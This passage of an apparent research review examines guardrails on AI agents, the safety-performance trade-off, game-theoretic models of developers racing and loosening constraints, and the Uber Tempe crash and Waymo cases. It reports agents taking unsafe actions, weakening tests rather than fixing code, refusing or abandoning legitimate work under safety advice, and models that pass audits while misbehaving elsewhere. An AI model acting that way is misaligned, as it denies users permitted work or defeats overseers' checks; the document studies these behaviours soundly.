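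For text, the researchers took 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10 on a scale covering safety, privacy, fairness and five other qualities, and tried three ways of improving them. Another language model rated the usefulness of the results from 1 to 5. The original answers had averaged 4.70.

| Method | Answers that reached the required score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the original model again, without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
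| Give the original model feedback and let it revise | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Have a separate safety-trained model rewrite the answer | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The separate model fixed almost every answer but reduced usefulness by 22.3 per cent. Giving the original model feedback preserved usefulness but fixed fewer answers. Many of the remaining failures concerned three qualities that nearly all the original answers lacked, including citing sources. With those three excluded, feedback fixed 86.6 per cent.

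A check on a tool call interferes only when it flags a problem, and in these tests it wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of calls. The rewriting model replaced whole answers, including the useful parts. To keep an agent useful, a developer would therefore do better to send a problem back to the agent with an explanation than to let another model take over its work.

### Guardrails that achieved little

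Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, built a set of tests in which ordinary requests can go wrong. In one, a user asks the agent to delete their YouTube browsing history, and the agent must leave the rest of the history alone. The researchers made 45 such tasks from existing ones that the agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete. For the guardrail, they prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview to judge each action, rather than testing a product of their own. If Gemini blocked an action, the agent could try twice more before the run ended.

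Without the guardrail, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guardrail stopped the other two runs. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had finished safely without it.

The judge had done much better on single actions, correctly classifying 79.9 per cent of 324 actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. This was the best result of the four guardrails tested, but the judge's accuracy was only 50 per cent on the actions taken from the risky tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the details that mislead the agent are also hard for the guardrail to recognise. A second model adds less protection when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

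Prediction doesn't reliably solve this problem. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails in which a model predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. One version let the agent ignore the prediction, while another blocked any action with a bad prediction and made the agent revise it. The table shows the results when predictions were binding. The first two columns give scores out of 100 for digital workflows, and the third gives the percentage of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

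| Agent's model | Following safety rules | Completing digital workflows | Safe success on household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

All four agents followed the rules better on digital workflows, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less. On household tasks, only Gemini completed more tasks safely. The guardrail's predictions also made agents process 6.31 times as much text per digital task and 3.15 times as much per household task. A developer charged per unit of text would pay for most of that increase, even where safety didn't improve.

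When agents could choose whether to consult predictions, they often reacted to them without becoming safer. In digital workflows, they changed their action after roughly nine in ten consultations, but Zhao and colleagues' measure of safety improvement did not exceed 20 per cent for any model. Some safety gains persisted when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, in which case an interruption that needs less computation might work nearly as well.

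### Advice for a coding agent

AgentGuard, from Dai and Wang at York University in Canada, gives an agent advice but can't block its actions. They analysed 461 recorded failures of coding agents and derived 15 guardrails from them. Each guardrail describes a situation, what the agent should avoid and what it should do instead. For instance, when a test fails, the agent should fix the program rather than weaken the test, unless the user asked to change the test. The agent loads only the advice relevant to its current instruction.

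Dai and Wang ran Claude Code, a coding agent, on 100 new tasks, three times with the advice and three times without. Each task included legitimate steps and one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| Outcome | Without advice (of 300 runs) | With advice (of 300 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormal behaviour | 207 | 80 |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 147 | 126 |
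| Legitimate work refused or abandoned unnecessarily | 0 | 58 |
| Everything handled correctly | 65 | 105 |

The advice made complete success much more common because it prevented abnormal behaviour more often than it caused unnecessary refusals. Three reviewers judged its effect on each run and found safety gains in 129 runs, 29 of which also lost legitimate work. In another 32 runs the advice only did harm, mostly by making the agent abandon work it could have finished. The average cost rose by only 2.5 per cent, from $0.158 to $0.162, and the average time by only about four seconds.

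Completed legitimate work fell from 49 to 42 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the fall could be due to chance, but the true loss could also be substantial. The unnecessary refusals are much harder to attribute to chance. Reviewers could see which runs had used the advice, and this may have influenced their judgements.

Every task contained a trap, so the results don't show how the advice would affect ordinary coding work. It might rarely matter there, or it might still make the agent give up too early. Because ordinary work would have fewer failures to prevent, even a few needless refusals could outweigh the advice's benefits for a company that judges the agent on finished work.

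### Safety trained into the model

Safety training can affect tasks that raise no safety question, because it changes the model itself. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that it made reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, safer but worse at reasoning.

Most of this loss is probably learning shortfall, since a model could in principle refuse to help with a crime without getting worse at algebra. A rule on tool calls leaves the model's reasoning unchanged, so it can reduce performance only by interfering with a call, slowing the agent down or changing how the agent uses its tools.

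Safety training may also fail to carry over from text to actions. Verma and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with the newer GPT-5.3. A smaller share of GPT-5.3's answers fell below their required score in all four subject areas where they could compare the two, including law (13.5 per cent, down from 31.0) and finance (5.0 per cent, down from 17.0). But without a guardrail, GPT-5.3 took unsafe actions in 16.8 per cent of runs, compared with 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.2. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3 is generally more willing to use tools because OpenAI designed it for coding agents. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

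Training also affects which guardrail works best. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking the agent's text alone reduced unsafe actions from 8.0 to 2.4 per cent, while checking its tool calls reduced them only to 6.8 per cent. Verma and colleagues explain that when this model refuses in text, it tends not to make the tool call either. With GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking tool calls worked better. A developer who changes the model therefore can't assume the old guardrail will work equally well.

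### Do safer agents also finish more work?

If safe agents were also more reliable, developers would have a commercial reason to make them safe. Some comparisons between models support the idea that safer agents are more reliable. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, without guardrails, GPT-5 broke rules in 20 per cent of runs and completed 68 per cent of tasks, while GPT-4o broke rules in 52 per cent and completed 36 per cent. A model that understands instructions better can both follow the rules and complete the task.

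Agents that follow rules more closely don't always complete fewer tasks. Among the four models that Zhao and colleagues tested without predictions, Qwen3.5-27B followed the rules best on digital workflows but had the lowest completion score. GPT-5.6-Terra had the highest completion score and came second on rules. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship between the two measures.

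Even a strong correlation across many models wouldn't show that adding a constraint to one of them helps it. The following figures are invented.

| Model | Unsafe runs, no guardrail | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Unsafe runs, with guardrail | Tasks completed, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 40% | 50% | 35% |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 30% | 55% |
| Large | 20% | 80% | 10% | 75% |

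The guardrail reduces task completion by 5 points for every model. With or without it, the models rank in the same order on safety as on completion, because larger models do better on both. The guardrail's effect therefore can't be inferred from this correlation.

To measure that, researchers have to test the same model with and without the constraint. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this for safety in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, testing 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios. In one, an agent under time pressure must not close a building permit before a fire inspection is complete. Each agent faced every scenario twice, once after being told it was trusted to work independently and once after being warned about safety risks and forbidden actions. On average, agents behaved unsafely in 47.1 per cent of episodes, and several exceeded 70 per cent. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most types of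 risk. The models' general ability can't explain the difference, since the same models were tested in both conditions.

In Hong and colleagues' airline test, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised completion from 36 to 68 per cent but left rule violations in a fifth of runs. Adding the guardrail to GPT-4o raised completion only to 48 per cent but eliminated the violations it was built to prevent. GPT-5 completed slightly more tasks with the guardrail than without it. A developer who sees both scores improve after upgrading the model might remove the guardrail, which would bring back the violations without increasing the number of completed tasks.

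## The argument that competing developers will loosen constraints

If a safety constraint makes an agent less useful and rivals sell agents without one, the developer has a reason to loosen it. Many writers on AI argue that competition can push every developer to do this, even when they would all be better off keeping their constraints. Formal models support this argument under some conditions and contradict it under others, depending largely on how severe the harm is and whether developers can see what their rivals are doing.

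### The premises

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give a short version of the worry: races create pressure to deploy systems before anyone has tested their safety adequately. For a constraint on an agent, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The constraint lowers performance that buyers or public rankings can see.
2. A developer's revenue depends on how its agent performs relative to its rivals' agents.
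3. The developer bears only part of the harm that the constraint prevents.
4. Nothing binds rivals to keep their own constraints.
5. Each developer therefore gains by loosening its constraint.

The conclusion also depends on whether loosening constraints brings in more revenue than the developer loses from its share of the extra harm.

### Two developers sharing $100 million

Suppose two developers sell similar agents and share a market worth $100 million a year (all figures are invented). Each agent has a constraint that lowers its performance by 5 points. A developer's share of the market depends on the gap between its agent's score and its rival's:

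share = 1/(1 + exp(−0.1 × gap))

If the two developers perform equally, each gets half the market. If only one drops its constraint, it leads by 5 points and gets 62.2 per cent of the market, leaving its rival 37.8 per cent.

Dropping the constraint also adds $20 million a year in expected harm. The developer that drops it bears 30 per cent of this, or $6 million, and people outside both companies bear the rest. The table gives one developer's yearly payoff in millions of dollars.

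| | Rival keeps its constraint | Rival drops its constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its constraint | 50 | 37.8 |
| Developer drops its constraint | 62.2 − 6 = 56.2 | 50 − 6 = 44 |

Dropping its constraint earns the developer an extra $6.2 million whatever its rival does. Its payoff rises from $50 million to $56.2 million if the rival keeps its constraint, and from $37.8 million to $44 million if the rival drops it. The rival faces the same choice. If both drop their constraints, neither has a lead, and each gets $44 million instead of the $50 million it would get if both kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

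When both developers drop their constraints, people outside the two companies suffer $28 million of harm. Buyers get better agents, but the illustration assumes that buyers don't spend more as a result. If better agents enlarged the market by more than $12 million, both developers would profit from dropping their constraints, and only outsiders would lose.

### Constraints that buyers might want

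Premise 1 is false for some constraints. In tests by Hong and colleagues, agents with simple rules on their tool calls completed at least as many tasks as agents without them. Moderate pessimism also often raises an agent's return. A developer would keep these constraints even if it didn't care about safety.

However, developers competing on performance would keep such constraints only as strict as the best score requires. For the depot robot, the level of pessimism that scored best still allowed routes that were too dangerous for workers.

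Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, makes a broader case against premise 1. He argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. One is Petri, an auditing agent that puts a model through long, realistic scenarios to draw out deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A second model scores the results, which gives developers a number to improve. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply in 2025 even as models became more capable, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made progress.

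If safety is as easy to measure as speed or accuracy, a safer agent may be a better product. But falling scores don't show that competition caused the fall, and Rinehart makes an exception for xAI, which competes in the same market. The scores also measure how a model tends to behave, not whether its developer has kept the guardrails around it. Training a model to do well on an audit may also produce one that passes the audit but misbehaves elsewhere, much as language models learn to exploit errors in a reward model. Rinehart himself says the trend isn't guaranteed to continue as capability grows.

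Cheaper computing might also help, by letting developers afford more safety and more performance at once. Jensen and colleagues examine this in a model where each developer divides the computing power it buys between the two. If X_p is the computing spent on performance and X_s the computing spent on safety, then

performance: p = B · X_p^β

safety: s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

Here, s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B are constants, α and β set how quickly computing improves safety and performance respectively, and θ sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ).

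Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of avoiding disaster start at 9 to 1, a 90 per cent chance. Doubling all spending then raises that chance to about 91.5 per cent if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to about 88.3 per cent if θ is 1.5, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the outcome safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. A negative θ, which means that better performance makes a system easier to keep safe, is close to Rinehart's view.

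They also find that making computing cheap enough for a single developer can bring the risk as close to zero as desired, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can instead raise the risk, since it may intensify the race.

### How much a lead is worth

Premise 2 leaves out much of what buyers care about, such as price, support and whether an agent works with their existing software. Many would never notice a difference of 5 points. If performance has only a weak effect on revenue, a developer gains less from dropping a constraint than it loses from its share of the harm.

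How strongly revenue responds to performance probably varies between markets. Leike observes that customers can easily switch between models they use through a programming interface, which suggests that performance matters a great deal in that market. A small difference in performance could also matter more if buyers try only the top-ranked agent.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the extreme case, where the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

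Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But the team wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

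If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses full safety.

The table applies their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1, so a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

| What teams know about skill | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in all three rows. Armstrong and colleagues note an exception when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be unskilled when there are more teams.

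A larger μ means that skill matters more to the outcome than cutting safety does, and it always makes the race safer. Likewise, if one of the two developers were already 30 points ahead, either would gain less than $3 million in revenue by dropping the constraint, and both would keep the constraint. The pressure to loosen is therefore greatest between developers whose agents perform about equally well.

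### When the developer suffers too

A serious accident could ruin the company that caused it, so a developer may bear much more of the harm than premise 3 suggests. But developers may still race even when they could lose everything they have gained.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier model by Han and colleagues that illustrates this argument. Two developers race towards a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves at a higher speed s. An unsafe winner has probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

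Suppose the prize is worth 100 per round of safe development, the unsafe speed is 1.5 and p is 50 per cent. If we ignore the small costs and earnings along the way, two safe developers tie and get 50 each. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, and finishing sooner would earn it 150 per round, but the risk of disaster halves this to 75. The safe developer gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get 37.5 each. As with the two developers sharing $100 million, each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been safe.

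Here the unsafe developer bears the whole loss, so a race doesn't require harm to outsiders. The developer only has to expect to take more from its rival than it loses through accidents. Harm to outsiders makes this more likely because the developer then bears less of the loss.

In this model, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent at a speed of 1.5. But when developers copy whichever strategy earns more, unsafe development spreads unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 per cent at the same speed. When p is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers race even though all of them would be better off if they didn't.

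The result changes when the final prize is so distant that earnings in each round matter more. Customers may then discover that a product is unsafe and refuse to buy it, leaving its developer with no earnings that round. When the risk is low, developers can even be too cautious, staying safe although all would gain from moving faster.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated developers that each compete with only some of the others. Arranging them in a regular grid barely changed the outcome. When a few developers had many competitors and most had few, as is common in real industries, unsafe development became less frequent under almost all conditions.

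Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

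In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why firms don't leave the race. If a catastrophe will probably happen anyway, it would affect a firm whether or not the firm took part, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win.

### Restraint without a binding rule

Premise 4 may matter less than it seems, because developers can restrain each other without a binding rule. Suppose the two developers sharing $100 million compete every year, and if one dropped its constraint, the other would permanently drop its own. The first to drop its constraint would gain $6.2 million in the first year and lose $6 million in every later year. A developer that cares enough about those later years would keep its constraint.

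*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this kind of restraint. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances.

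Racing means developing at full speed all the time. Pacing means that the leading firm waits when it gets too far ahead of safety, and that both firms then advance with safety. Two comparisons determine which of these can last:

- **Both race or both pace.** Racing makes each firm's profit grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) is lower than this, racing is worth more to both firms, and pacing can't last.
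- **One firm slows while the other races regardless.** The slower firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α, since its rival advances anyway. If the hazard is higher than this, slowing down pays even against a rival that never does, so constant racing can't last.

For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Only racing can last at a hazard below 0.5, only pacing can last above 1, and either can last in between. At a hazard of 0.9, with the discount rate that Fudenberg and Koh use, pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit and racing about 0.345. But a firm that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing gets only about 0.340, so two firms that are already racing can be stuck racing even though both would prefer to pace.

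This is a strong objection to the conclusion that every developer gains by loosening, but it holds only when the potential harm is severe. When the hazard is low, the firms race. A deleted file or a mistaken refund rarely threatens the survival of the developer responsible, let alone its rival's, so fear of a shared disaster would do little to stop developers from loosening the constraints that prevent such mistakes.

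Restraint of this kind also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm that secretly races during this period builds a lead that its rival can't erase. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay.

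Constraints on agents may be even harder for rivals to observe. A developer does not need to release anything new to raise the threshold at which a guardrail blocks an action, and a rival might learn of the change only after an accident.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information usually makes the race more dangerous. The teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risk. Information helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can use it to respond.

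### A race of 18 months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much difference a common rule might make. In the model, three laboratories each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into more capable models. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

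The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win it. The formula for this chance has the same form as the two developers' market-share formula, but uses months of head start instead of performance points. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
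|---|---|---|---|
| All three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose that speed. The model's result of 69 months depends on those assumptions.

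The gap is so large because a racing laboratory requires a much larger reduction in risk before it accepts a delay. It waits another month only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. For scale, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Under a rule shared by all the laboratories, which Gan chooses to maximise their combined value, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Of the 0.083, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from each laboratory ignoring the harm a catastrophe would do to its rivals, and 0.0025 from the ordinary preference for earlier profits.

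These amounts overstate how much of the danger the contest alone explains. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. But even with the contest, it would fall to 33 per cent if each laboratory took full account of the danger from its own research. The two causes reinforce each other, so the share that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which cause is removed first.

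One laboratory's restraint achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. The laboratory itself becomes less dangerous, but its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more hopeful, and expect competitors to slow down too if a single firm's commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory is worth without it, and by speeding up if it is small.

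Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so laboratories in the model still gain as much from speeding up. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every laboratory devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories raced faster, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent.

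The model concerns the speed of development, so it can't predict whether a developer would loosen a guardrail or a limit on an agent's actions. It also leaves out revenue from customers during the race and laboratories' choice of how much to spend on safety. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller gain than when the chance is 75 per cent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no level of competition is consistent with the assumed racing speed.

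### How people behaved in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company that got furthest won 100 units, or the two companies split the prize if they tied.

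Choosing Unsafe also risked a setback, in which a participant who had won or tied lost everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

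The rules of the game may partly explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A participant who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 units. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent, choosing Unsafe just once wins the whole prize with a 10 per cent chance of a setback, which raises the expected payoff to about 99 units. If the maximum is 60 per cent, the chance of a setback is about 7 per cent, so the decision is nearly the same.

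The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that when the companies were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This held whether or not the analysis accounted for the participant's first-round choice.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both participants had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent in one version of the analysis, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other version, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). If the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates suggest that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

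These patterns fit the idea that developers loosen constraints in response to each other, but the researchers found them only after their original predictions had failed. The analysis also can't establish that one participant's move caused the other's, because each choice depended on the whole race up to that point. The risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment didn't test whether people take more risks when others bear the harm. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people less careful without a comparison group of participants who develop alone.

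## What developers and users have done with constraints under pressure

Developers have loosened constraints on working agents, but their recorded reasons are mostly false alarms, technical conflicts and the wish to expand. Two AI companies cite competition more openly, in policies that let them relax their own rules because of what rivals do. In 2026, OpenAI also paused training and shelved a finished model, largely after its agents had caused incidents.

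### Constraints on agents and promises by developers

An automatic brake on the depot robot is a constraint on the agent. A promise by the robot's maker to stop developing faster robots until injuries fall restrains the maker. The maker could break that promise and leave every brake in place, or keep it and quietly weaken the brakes.

The argument about competition concerns safety constraints on agents, so only changes to the agents themselves test it directly. A broken promise shows that a developer responds to its rivals, but not that it will sell a less constrained agent.

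The public record is also incomplete, because developers can loosen a constraint without announcing it. The cases below can show how and why they do so, but not how often.

### Emergency braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

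The US National Transportation Safety Board used data from an Uber self-driving test car to reconstruct the car's collision with a pedestrian. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes three protections that Uber had weakened or removed.

| Protection | What Uber did | Reason given | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
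| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed it by one second, and ruled out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres for no reason | Ended the delay and allowed hard braking to soften a crash |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Switched both off whenever Uber's software was driving | The two companies' radars shared frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands | Changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on priorities, so that both systems could run |
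| A second employee in the car | Went from two employees to one in autumn 2017 | A new tablet simplified the work, and Uber could run more cars | Went back to two |

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

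The one-second delay then began, giving the software time to check that the danger was real and the employee a chance to take over, although no alert sounded. When the delay ended, the braking that Uber permitted could no longer prevent a crash. The software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Ending the delay alone would have made little difference at that point. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s², about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, and it also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software registered the emergency. If it had started to brake immediately within both limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast, which would have cut the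 speed to roughly 23 mph. (These are simple calculations that ignore any lag in the brakes and the slight slowing already under way.)

The protections that Uber had removed might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also estimated that an attentive employee would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

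Each protection had a drawback for Uber. Braking for false alarms is a form of over-blocking, the second employee had to be paid, and the two radars interfered with each other. Engineers later fixed the interference by changing a frequency, although it had looked like a reason to choose one system over the other. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it ended the braking delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, and the lower speed may partly explain the result.

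The accident also harmed Uber. The company stopped testing on public roads for nine months, Arizona suspended its permission to test there, and Uber closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 vehicle operators. The NTSB found that Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager and had not adequately assessed the risks of its tests. Uber had not deliberately risked these losses for smoother driving. A developer can therefore loosen a commercially worthwhile constraint because it has not estimated the losses an accident would cause.

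### Ride quality and rivals at Uber

None of the reasons in the table mentions a competitor. The evidence for competitive pressure comes from reporters. Business Insider spoke to seven people who worked in Uber's self-driving unit at the time of the accident and read internal emails. It reported in 2018 that the unit's leaders feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the unit because it was far behind other companies, and that they planned to impress him with a demonstration ride.

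In November 2017, according to the same article, a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. A few weeks later, they restored some of its ability to swerve but not its ability to brake hard. Matousek and Bort wrote in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that emergency braking was turned off partly to impress Khosrowshahi.

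The engineers' email instead argued that sudden manoeuvres were themselves dangerous if the employee at the wheel didn't take over and other drivers weren't paying attention. Uber described a similar concern about false alarms to the NTSB. One employee told the reporters that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, but this doesn't establish that the engineers made the change for that reason. Business Insider reported that Uber's leaders later played down its article in front of staff and implied that it wasn't factual.

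The documents therefore support false alarms as the reason for the braking delay. The claim that ride quality was a reason comes from unnamed employees, though the two-day gap between the document and the email makes it more plausible. The link to competition is even less direct. If competition mattered, it worked through managers' fear of losing their project rather than through lost sales, since Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that same month.

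The decision to remove the second employee is more clearly connected to speed of development. Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to increase the number of test cars, and employees told the reporters that the change let the unit log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers. At the time, companies treated miles driven without human help as a measure of progress, and Uber later admitted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". Fortune (2018) reported that Uber's cars had failed more often than its competitors' for over a year before the crash, and that some employees had objected to putting only one person in each car. Uber was behind on a public measure and had an obvious reason to want more miles, but no document shows it citing a rival when it made the decision.

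### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made its cars less cautious while they were carrying passengers. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said the cars had to be assertive for Waymo to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

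Part of this change corrects over-blocking. Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Traffic law forbids crossing a double yellow line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic. A robotaxi that waits behind the truck loses time and may not make anyone safer. Waymo's cars now go around the truck, as a human driver would.

Other behaviour in Bindley's account is harder to defend. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after watching it make an illegal U-turn. Another changed lanes without signalling, and a pedestrian described one that began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front. Waymo declined to discuss individual incidents. A handful of sightings can't show whether violations became more common. The company's figure of 91 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers can't show this either, because it doesn't compare the assertive software with the cautious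 software it replaced.

The commercial benefit is easier to see, because Waymo had been losing fares to human drivers through extra caution. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymo for trips downtown after once getting stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes. She now takes it there and thinks it handles traffic at least as well as an Uber driver.

Waymo made this decision itself, and the reason on record is growth. Ludwick did not name a rival, but it is reasonable to infer that competition with human-driven services played a part, since passengers can easily switch to them.

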